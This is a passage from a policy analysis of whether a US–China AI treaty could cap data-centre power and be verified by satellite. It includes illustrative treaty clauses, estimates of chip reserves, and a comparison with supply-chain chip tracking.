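The last two rows are forecasts for buildings whose sites were still empty land in May 2026. Google might build them later, or with less efficient chips, than Epoch AI expects. But by Epoch AI's estimate, the first three buildings were all running by mid-2026, and the third already had nearly three times the computing power of the first.

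The projection also assumes that the old chips stay in place. If Google eventually put chips as good as those in the fifth building into all five, the campus would have about 2 million H100-equivalents on the same 395 megawatts, ten times its present total. Companies have a reason to do this even without a treaty. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026), a Bloomberg column, reports a suggestion from the research firm BloombergNEF that companies short of space could replace older chips in existing data centres with Nvidia's latest.

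Such a swap could also create a hidden reserve, because the old chips still work and their owner could store them in a warehouse at little cost. A treaty that counted halls or megawatts would no longer cover those chips once they left the data center.

### How quickly the ratio rises

Two records give a rough idea of the yearly gain in efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months, and the record for computing power has doubled every 7. Over a year:

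computing power: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.28 times

IT power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.30 times

computing power per megawatt: 3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43 times

The record-setting sites have gained roughly 40 per cent a year in computing per megawatt. At that rate, a fixed limit in megawatts would allow twice as much computing after about two years and six times as much after five, the intended life of the Interim Agreement. The Soviet Union took seven years to multiply its warheads by 2.5 under SALT I. Lowering the limit each year could offset the gain, but only if the parties could agree on how fast to lower it.

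The rate of improvement is uncertain. The records cover little more than two years, and each depends on which chips one company bought. Performance per megawatt at Omaha rose by about 58 per cent a year between the first building and the third. Nvidia claims a much bigger jump for its new Rubin chips, at 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. That is the seller's own figure, and it may partly reflect faster memory or less precise arithmetic, neither of which H100-equivalents take into account. At Horinger, performance per megawatt would fall with the next building.

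A treaty could change the rate, because owners with a fixed allowance of megawatts would pay more for efficiency than owners with plenty of power, who can choose chips for their price or software. Nvidia's successor to Rubin is due in 2028, so a five-year agreement signed now would probably cover at least two generations of the company's chips.

### One range for an unknown site

Suppose that an analyst finds a new AI data centre in satellite images, estimates its IT power at 100 megawatts, and has no idea which chips it uses. Two errors matter. The estimate of power has the usual 80 per cent range of 71 to 140 megawatts. For the chips, halls running in 2026 range from about 450 H100-equivalents per megawatt in Horinger's first building to about 1,400 in Omaha's third. If both errors go the same way:

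low: 71 × 450 ≈ 32,000 H100-equivalents

high: 140 × 1,400 ≈ 196,000 H100-equivalents

The two errors are unlikely to reach their limits together. If they are independent, and the range for the chips also covers about 80 per cent of cases, the combined 80 per cent range is about 41,000 to 154,000, with a middle value of 79,000 and a factor of about 1.9 either way. This is only a rough guide, because the range for the chips is a judgement based on two campuses.

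Better cameras would hardly narrow the range of possible chip counts. Even if the analyst knew that the site had exactly 100 megawatts, the range would still run from 45,000 to 140,000 chips. Knowing which type of chip the site held would help much more, leaving an uncertainty of only a factor of 1.4. For a commercial site in the United States, analysts can often guess the type from the owner and the opening date. For a secret site in China, they would have to guess whether it held Huawei chips, smuggled Nvidia chips, or both.

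Some sites would fall outside even the wider range. A half-empty AI hall could be well below it, and a hall full of storage equipment might contain no AI chips at all. The planned buildings at Omaha would be far above the range.

Errors in the chip estimates for individual sites might not cancel out across a whole country, because a country can move most of its data halls to a new generation of chips at about the same time.

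### Chips that wait for power

Everything so far concerns installed chips. The clearest public statement about uninstalled chips came in late 2025 from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him saying on a podcast that Microsoft's problem was power and that it might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". The company lacked "warm shells", which TechRadar explains as empty data centre buildings ready for hardware.

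Nadella didn't say how many chips were in storage. Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that the industry would soon, perhaps later that year, be making more chips "than we can turn on", according to Fortune (2026). In the autumn, Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that there were "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them", as Bryant reports. They expected American data centres to lack about a third of the power that chips sold through 2028 would need.

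When power is short, buyers can delay their chip orders instead of filling warehouses. Amazon's managers have said that the company typically buys servers and network equipment "a few months" before a data centre opens. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power needs about $26 billion of servers and network equipment and $12 billion of land, buildings and utilities. Storing that equipment for a year would leave $26 billion idle while newer chips surpassed it.

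A government might accept that cost for a reserve it thought it needed. Huawei has already kept a reserve of chip components. Advanced AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which US export controls make hard for China to buy. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of this memory and of unfinished chips in 2024 and 2025. Memory left over from the end of 2024 and some smuggled in 2025 could go into about 430,000 chips in 2026. These components had no server hall, cooling tower or power line, so counting infrastructure would not have revealed them.

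Chips in the normal delay between sale and use also form a kind of reserve. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. If each chip takes a quarter of a year to enter use, then on average nearly 1.5 million Nvidia chips are on trucks, in warehouses or in halls that have not opened yet. That is more than the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could trace. Doubling the delay to half a year would double the number waiting without changing anything outside the halls.

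### Chips sold, owned and located

Subtracting the number of chips running from the number sold would give only a rough estimate of how many are in storage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has the best public sales figures. It counts chips that manufacturers have delivered, whether or not they are online, so it should include those in storage. But most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 either way, and it doesn't subtract chips that have broken down or been scrapped.

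Researchers know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Epoch AI had traced 78 per cent of the chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's world total to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China but not attributed to any particular company, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. The sites on Epoch AI's list held about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power in December 2026. The two percentages measure different things at different dates, but the gap is large enough that researchers know who owns millions of chips without knowing where those chips are.

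Knowing who owns a chip is weak evidence that it is in use. Epoch AI estimates the large cloud companies' holdings mainly from Nvidia's revenue and analysts' estimates, so the totals would include any chips in the companies' warehouses. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of the company's data centres, so any spare chips xAI had in a warehouse would be missing from its total and counted under other or unknown owners. Epoch AI also does not model smuggled chips in China separately in this tally.

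Subtracting the chips in use from the chips sold therefore cannot reliably measure a reserve of any plausible size. If companies have bought 30 million H100-equivalents and are running 27 million, 3 million are in storage. A 10 per cent error in the sales figure would make the estimated reserve either zero or twice its true size. Sales records are still useful for checking an owner's declaration, because an owner who hid chips would have to account for every chip on its invoices.

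### Halls or chips

The initial effect of a limit on data halls depends on whether halls or chips are in shorter supply. If there are more chips than the halls can hold, each hall that a treaty forbids leaves some chips idle. But a limit set at the present number of halls has no effect while those halls still have room for more chips.

The evidence for the United States conflicts. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a March 2026 article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that silicon was the main constraint. They wrote that TSMC could not make enough of the wafers used for most new AI chips and would not fully meet demand for two years, and that memory was scarce too. They added that rental prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. The rental prices are weaker evidence than the wafer shortage, because customers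 rent chips that are already running, and a shortage of data center halls would also raise those prices.

By the autumn more people were describing power as a bottleneck. Li (李), in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Morgan Stanley estimates an American power shortfall of 32 gigawatts for 2026 to 2028. The heads of Nvidia and Broadcom had both said that power was harder to arrange than chips or memory, though both companies sell chips and would not want investors to blame them for delays. Li also describes a 1.3-gigawatt Oracle project in Wisconsin that may not have full power until October 2028, or spring 2029 in a worse case. Servers could be installed there long before there is power to run them, and satellite images would show finished halls.

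Bryant cites the research firm Currence, which found that half of the large data centre projects announced for 2026 had not started construction. SemiAnalysis thinks talk of widespread delay is overdone. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would have built in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent, and its forecast for rented space by less than 5 per cent. The two findings are compatible, because many announced projects were never likely to be built on time and a careful forecaster would have left them out. Even Morgan Stanley expected only about 5 gigawatts of planned American capacity to slip to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

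In October 2026 SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction, forecast that 50 gigawatts would open in 2027, and warned that the shortage could move to chips. A rough calculation supports the warning. At the B200's 2.1 kilowatts each, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips of 2026 need about 12 gigawatts of IT power, and somewhat more in practice because many are newer models that draw more power. Other companies' chips will need some of the 50 gigawatts, and ordinary computing will presumably use some too, but chip production would still have to grow a great deal to fill the rest.

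In China, chips are clearly scarcer than power. Musk said at Davos that China did not share America's problem with power. Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, mainly because it cannot get enough memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that the shortage will get worse as demand grows. Empty racks at Horinger are consistent with a chip shortage.

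In late 2026, powered halls therefore look somewhat scarcer than chips in the United States, while chips look much scarcer than halls in China. A freeze on halls would hold back American companies almost at once. China could keep filling its empty racks, and could do so quickly if export policy changed. The Council considers a case where the United States sells China 3 million H200s, which use about as much power as H100s. By the formula, these chips would need about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, 26 times what Horinger has now. If China already had that much spare capacity, the halls would already have been counted when the chips arrived.

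A long freeze would eventually make data halls scarcer than chips everywhere, if chip factories kept working. Nvidia's 2026 chips need 12 gigawatts, about four-fifths of the IT power of all 96 sites on Epoch AI's list. Without new halls, the next year's chips would replace older ones or go into storage, unless their makers cut production.

### How fast stored chips could start work

Installing chips in a finished hall is much quicker than building the hall. Epoch AI allows three months to fit all the servers in a 46-megawatt building at Horinger that was structurally complete in September 2026. Google's third building at Omaha took about 20 months from foundation to operation. The fastest builders are quicker. A SemiAnalysis report from Inner Mongolia describes 120 megawatts built within a year.

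Musk plans to build even faster. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, aims to add 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027 alone. No company has built that fast before, so the plan is weak evidence of what is possible.

Chips may be arriving at Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site, faster than the power to run them. In an autumn 2026 post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026), Musk said the site would have about 1.2 million Blackwell chips by the end of the year. At 2.1 kilowatts each, they would need about 2.5 gigawatts of IT power, but Epoch AI lists 946 megawatts for the site, enough for around 450,000 chips. Each Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and if Musk was counting those separately, the total would be 600,000 chips needing 1.25 gigawatts. Otherwise, SpaceX must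 add a great deal of power by the new year or leave many of the chips unused until it does.

Suppose now that a government under a ceiling has 1 gigawatt of IT power in its halls, with older chips that provide 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 500,000 in all. It secretly buys B200s and keeps them in a warehouse. When it decides to break out, it can take either of two routes:

| | New halls for the stored chips | Stored chips in the old halls |
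|---|---|---|
| IT power afterwards | 2 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| H100-equivalents afterwards | about 1.7 million | about 1.2 million |
| Likely time | 1 to 3.6 years | a few months, if enough crews are available |
| Visible from outside | Land clearing, roofs, cooling, substations | Perhaps some extra lorries |

Refilling existing halls with new chips multiplies the country's computing power by 2.4 and gives the rival almost no warning, whereas building new halls gives a long one. The government would need about 480,000 B200s, which fit into about 6,700 NVL72 racks and, unlike missiles, would need no special vehicles.

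The estimate of a few months may be optimistic. An old air-cooled hall cannot take NVL72 racks without new pipes and pumps for liquid cooling, and sometimes stronger floors and different power cables. Most of this work is indoors, but it requires skilled workers, who are scarce enough in the United States that top electricians earn $750,000 a year, according to Bryant. The government could avoid much of the delay by installing the pipes and cables in advance, during ordinary maintenance.

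## What an infrastructure ceiling would have to say

A cap on halls alone would do little to restrain a government with a warehouse full of newer chips, so an infrastructure ceiling would need several supporting rules. The indented clauses below are an invented example of how those rules might read in an agreement between two governments, such as the United States and China. Parts of them are adapted from the two SALT agreements and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

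### The unit and the number

> 1. Each party keeps the total IT power of its covered sites at or below 10,000 megawatts. A covered site is any group of computing buildings less than 1 kilometre apart that can together use 10 megawatts or more, whoever owns them.

A limit on the number of sites would encourage owners to make each one bigger, so the clause counts megawatts. Its 10-megawatt threshold is roughly the size of the smallest hall that satellites can reliably find when nobody is hiding it. The clause ignores ownership so that a company can't avoid being counted by dividing a 36-megawatt campus among four subsidiaries with 9 megawatts each. The company could still avoid being counted by building 9-megawatt halls 2 kilometres apart. Grouping halls over a longer distance would include those, but in a city it would also include the server rooms of offices and hospitals.

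> 2. A site's IT power is the most that its installed power supply or its installed cooling can support, whichever is lower.

This clause counts capacity, so nobody needs meter readings. It uses the lower of power and cooling capacity because computers need both. Using the higher figure would more than double the count for a site like Google's in Omaha, which seems to have far more cooling than it uses. Owners might respond by removing the spare units that protect against breakdowns. But the lower figure lets an owner install extra cooling openly and add the power later. That could happen quickly, since xAI added 30 turbines at Southaven in under seven weeks.

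The two governments would also need an allowance for error. Suppose they agree to ignore any excess below 10 per cent, or 1,000 megawatts. At the world average of early 2026, this would power about 860,000 H100-equivalents, not far short of OpenAI's whole Abilene campus. A much smaller allowance would lead to false accusations, because the total of outside estimates for 25 equal sites could easily be wrong by 7 per cent.

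### Building, replacing and dismantling

> 3. After the cut-off date, neither party starts building a covered site or adds buildings to one. Owners may finish any building whose foundations were complete on that date.

Without this clause, a government could build unlimited empty halls, which would not count toward its total until power and cooling were installed. Foundations are a better test than cleared land, because a government could clear many sites in the weeks before the agreement. A cutoff date announced in advance would still set off a rush to pour concrete. The governments could avoid that by choosing a date in the past, since archived satellite images would show how far construction had progressed at each site by then.

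Even so, the clause could allow a great deal of building. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts under construction, about three times the facility power of all the sites on Epoch AI's list.

> 4. A party may build a replacement site after dismantling sites with at least as much IT power. Dismantling must go far enough that restoring a site would take as long as building a new one.

The SALT I commission set the same standard for silos, and crews met it with explosives. Data centres are harder to disable without destroying them. Satellite images would easily show that an owner had removed the cooling towers and transformers, but the owner could replace them within months. To meet the standard, the owner would probably have to demolish the building.

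Sealing the hall would be cheaper. Under a similar rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the owner must switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they are off. Confirming this requires people or equipment inside the building.

### Keeping sites in view

> 5. Neither party interferes with the other's satellites or deliberately conceals a covered site from them. At new buildings, cooling equipment and transformers stand in the open.

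The first sentence and the matching article in Scher and colleagues' draft both follow SALT I. But the draft defines national technical means much more broadly, to include cyber and signals intelligence. Promising not to interfere with those would come close to promising not to stop the other side's hackers, and a government that tolerates satellites might well refuse.

The second sentence is needed because a ban on "deliberate" concealment is easy to evade. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors for temperature control, and an owner could similarly describe a roof over the fans as a sunshade. Requiring owners to leave equipment in the open avoids arguments about motives, though it would raise costs where the equipment needs shelter.

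> 6. Within 120 days, each party gives the other a list of its covered sites, with coordinates, plans, and the make and number of all outdoor power and cooling units. Each party updates its list every 90 days.

The deadlines come from Scher and colleagues, whose own register would also list the chips' type, quantity and serial numbers and describe the links between them. Details of outdoor equipment are much less sensitive but would still help. If Epoch AI had known the make of the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site, it probably would not have overestimated the power there fourfold.

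With a list of declared sites, satellites would mostly check those sites instead of searching a whole country, and any undeclared hall above 10 megawatts would be a violation, whatever was running inside it. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty that reduced long-range nuclear arms, offers a precedent. Its parties exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a classified agreement.

### Settling disputes

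> 7. A joint commission considers complaints. The accused party answers within ten days, and a disputed site counts towards that party's total until both sides agree otherwise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for such answers, and Scher and colleagues shorten this to five because digital technology moves quickly. But a quick answer may not settle the matter. The dispute over the Soviet silos of 1973 lasted four years. Counting a disputed site until the dispute is resolved would encourage its owner to produce evidence, but it would also encourage a rival to dispute every aluminium smelter. The agreement would therefore have to limit how many megawatts either side could dispute at once.

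Inspectors could settle many cases in a day. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country must admit them within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, but it need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year. At that rate, it would take nearly seven years to visit the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The decision also requires consensus in an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, so either government could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory.

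### Chips in storage

> 8. Neither party holds more uninstalled AI chips than it needs for three months of normal replacement. Retired chips count as uninstalled until both parties have confirmed their destruction.

If chips last five years and owners replace them at a steady rate, three months' supply is one-twentieth of the stock. But the spares would be the newest chips. If they do twice as much computing per megawatt as the average installed chip, which is realistic, the permitted reserve comes to about a tenth of the country's computing power.

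The second sentence is based on Scher and colleagues' rule that broken and surplus chips count as working until officials certify their destruction. Their draft also allows a limit on how many AI chips the world makes each year, high enough to replace ageing chips but too low for stockpiling.

Satellites cannot check any of this, and a government with enough access to check it could count all the chips directly. But without the clause, either side could legally stockpile for a breakout.

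### A ceiling that has to fall

> 9. Each year the ceiling falls in proportion to the gain in computing power per megawatt.

Let P be the ceiling in megawatts, c the computing power per megawatt at the start, and g the factor by which computing power per megawatt grows each year. After t years:

computing power under a fixed ceiling = P × c × g^t

ceiling that keeps computing power level = P ÷ g^t

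In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. With that rate, a ceiling of 10,000 megawatts and a start at 860 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the figures are:

| Years | H100-equivalents under a fixed ceiling | Ceiling that keeps them at 8.6 million |
|---|---|---|
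| 0 | 8.6 million | 10,000 MW |
| 1 | 13.8 million | 6,250 MW |
| 2 | 22.0 million | 3,906 MW |
| 3 | 35.2 million | 2,441 MW |
| 4 | 56.4 million | 1,526 MW |
| 5 | 90.2 million | 954 MW |

A fixed ceiling would therefore permit more than ten times as much computing after five years. Scher and colleagues' draft calls for a review conference every three years, but the permitted amount of computing would already have quadrupled by the first one.

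The governments would have to keep measuring g, because small errors compound. The largest data centres of the past two years suggest a slower rate, about 1.43-fold a year. If the ceiling fell at that rate while chips improved 1.6-fold a year, after five years they would have 75 per cent more computing power than they intended. The opposite mistake would leave them with 43 per cent less.

The formula also assumes that the mix of old and new chips stays the same. Suppose a country splits its power evenly among five yearly generations of chips. The average chip is then about half as efficient as the newest. The country could double its computing power, on top of the yearly growth, by replacing all its chips at once, and a ceiling based on the newest chips would not prevent this.

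A bigger obstacle is that the two sides' chips may improve at different rates. Suppose American chips improve 1.6-fold a year and Chinese chips only 1.2-fold, and the ceiling is lowered each year to offset the American rate. After five years China would have less than a quarter of its original computing power (0.75^5 ≈ 0.24), while the United States would still have all of its own. China would be very unlikely to accept those terms. If each country's ceiling followed its own rate instead, each would want to understate how fast its chips were improving.

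A falling ceiling would also be expensive. Lowering it from 10,000 megawatts to 954 would mean dismantling about 9 gigawatts of halls. In Epoch AI's cost model, the land, buildings and utilities for that much IT power cost about $109 billion. The owners would keep the land and could sell some of the equipment, but they would have to demolish buildings only a few years old.

Scher and colleagues instead propose restricting research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. If that worked, g would fall towards 1 and the ceiling could stay where it was, but such research is hard to monitor.

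Without limits on research, no practical ceiling could stop AI systems from becoming more capable. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. To offset both trends, the ceiling would have to fall by a factor of 4.8 each year, reaching about 4 megawatts after five years.

### Following the chips instead

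Scher and Thiergart think governments should track AI chips through the supply chain and not rely on finding secret data centres. They give four reasons:

- A state could hide the data centres that matter. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.
- Developers can combine many such clusters for one training run.
- Chips are closer to what an agreement is trying to control. Inspectors who entered a data centre would end up looking for AI chips anyway.
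- The supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories are needed for AI chip production.

Hidden clusters need not draw power from the grid, which strengthens the point about hiding. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that can each generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts. A few of these could power a sizeable network of hidden clusters without a visible substation.

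The supply-chain argument is weaker for Huawei's chips, because outsiders can monitor Chinese factories only if Beijing lets them in. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement that also involves the United States.

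Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track every new chip into a monitored facility, they have to search for hidden halls only once, when the agreement begins. Without tracking, new chips can keep flowing to hidden sites, so the search never ends. They also think production tracking still works when an agreement has to cover small clusters, which are hopeless to search for. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would each check that the other was tracking its chips honestly.

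All this requires far more access than counting halls. Scher and colleagues would register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They chose that threshold partly because 16 H100s would take two years to complete the largest training run their draft allows, and partly because few private individuals own that many. They admit that clusters this small would be difficult to find.

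A national ceiling on megawatts could not enforce a limit on the size of a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in eight proposals, four of which set a maximum size for a training run. The strictest is 10^24 operations, in Scher and colleagues' draft, and the loosest is 10^27. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about training speed, 32,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 operations in a year. Supplying that capacity with Nvidia's B200 chips takes about 26 megawatts, or 0.26 per cent of the 10,000-megawatt ceiling. A country well within its ceiling could therefore exceed even the loosest of these limits in a single data hall.

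### Satellite images as one source among several

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellite surveillance. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Two allow caps on chip production. The comparison lists no caps on buildings, cooling or power, which suggests that researchers see visible infrastructure mainly as evidence rather than something to limit.

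*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, gives satellites a minor role. They looked for methods that could completely verify part of an agreement, and found plausible defences against every way of cheating they had identified. Satellite images failed that test because an owner can hide a data centre underground, underwater or inside another kind of building. They prefer security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

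They still see a use for satellites, because hiding from them creates other risks. Few companies have built data centres underwater, so a government that hired one would have to trust the company's staff to keep quiet. Even if satellites never detected the site, they would have forced the government to involve people who could talk.

The Federation of American Scientists is more enthusiastic about images but recommends them only as "one complementary layer" for checking future agreements. Its study focuses on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, five to ten times the minimum in the illustrative rule.

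### What a count of infrastructure could do first

The best argument for counting infrastructure is that governments could begin at once, because satellites are already in orbit. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that rules on AI in data centres could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One of their schemes needs special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential tests. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features on chips to take two to five years to develop.

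Inspectors and whistleblowers need no new technology either, but a rival can refuse to admit inspectors and intimidate whistleblowers. Inspectors may also see things unrelated to the agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that some medium and large data centres run classified government networks, so opening all of them to foreign inspectors would meet strong resistance. A count from orbit reveals very little that the other side's satellites have not already photographed, although a declared list would confirm where classified halls are.

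An infrastructure freeze might therefore be useful as a temporary measure while governments set up a chip register, because its gaps are smaller over a short period. At 1.6-fold annual growth, a fixed ceiling would permit about 26 per cent more computing after six months, compared with nearly 950 per cent more after five years. Stored chips would remain a danger even over six months.

Scher and colleagues discuss a staged start that would suit an infrastructure ceiling. Governments would declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Satellites could check most of these declarations. Scher and colleagues worry that stages would give states more opportunity to hide chips, and their main draft sets a single deadline of 120 days.

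### The burden on ordinary computing

Most data centres are not AI data centres. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI. AI's share has almost certainly grown since, but a ceiling on every hall above 10 megawatts would still affect banks, shops, hospitals and government offices.

Suppose that 8,000 of a country's 10,000 megawatts power ordinary computing. If the ceiling covers that 8,000, the government can switch those data halls to AI and have five times as much AI capacity without building anything. The falling ceiling would also leave ordinary users badly short of capacity, because after five years the whole country would have 954 megawatts, less than an eighth of what ordinary computing used at the start. Ordinary processors will become more efficient, but probably not by enough to make up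 for that.

Exempting ordinary computing would solve this problem, but somebody would have to determine which halls were exempt, and satellite images cannot show this. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping AI chips away from unrelated computers, much as START I kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites. They concede that companies often house the two together and that separating them might not be worth the trouble. Separate buildings would simplify inspections, but inspectors would still have to go inside.

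A higher minimum size would spare most ordinary data centres, but it would also exempt some very large AI clusters. With a minimum of 100 megawatts, an owner could build any number of 99-megawatt halls, and each could hold about 120,000 H100-equivalents if it used B200s.

### Proposals in late 2026

Recent American measures on data centres deal more with electricity bills and local effects than with a treaty. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centres pay for power grid upgrades, passed a vote 417 to 3 in September, as Hale reports in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (2026). In October, according to Harder's *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (2026), lawmakers were considering new costs and restrictions for data centres while trying to speed up the energy projects that AI needs. Faster energy projects would work against a ceiling on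 power.

Texas plans to slow construction and make developers disclose more before they build, as Combs reports in *Texas to slow down data centre construction amid AI boom* (2026). If the state publishes those disclosures, outsiders will find it easier to count data centres there. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) supports a Limits to AI Act to restrict the threats that AI poses to people and nature. These efforts show that some voters and politicians would accept limits on data centres for reasons unrelated to arms control. But a country that adopts a limit by itself gets no assurance about its rivals.

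The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise arrive in the scenario. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says the plan seeks declarations and retrofitted equipment covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's public list of data centres covers about 46 per cent, so a count based on similar sources would fall far short of the plan's target.

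Friedman objects that every verification system requires trust. The two governments would have to trust each other's starting declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying what the inspectors found and the body that settled disputes. Counting halls from orbit would remove the need for monitoring hardware and many of the inspectors. The governments would still have to agree on the starting total, which halls to count and how to settle disputes.
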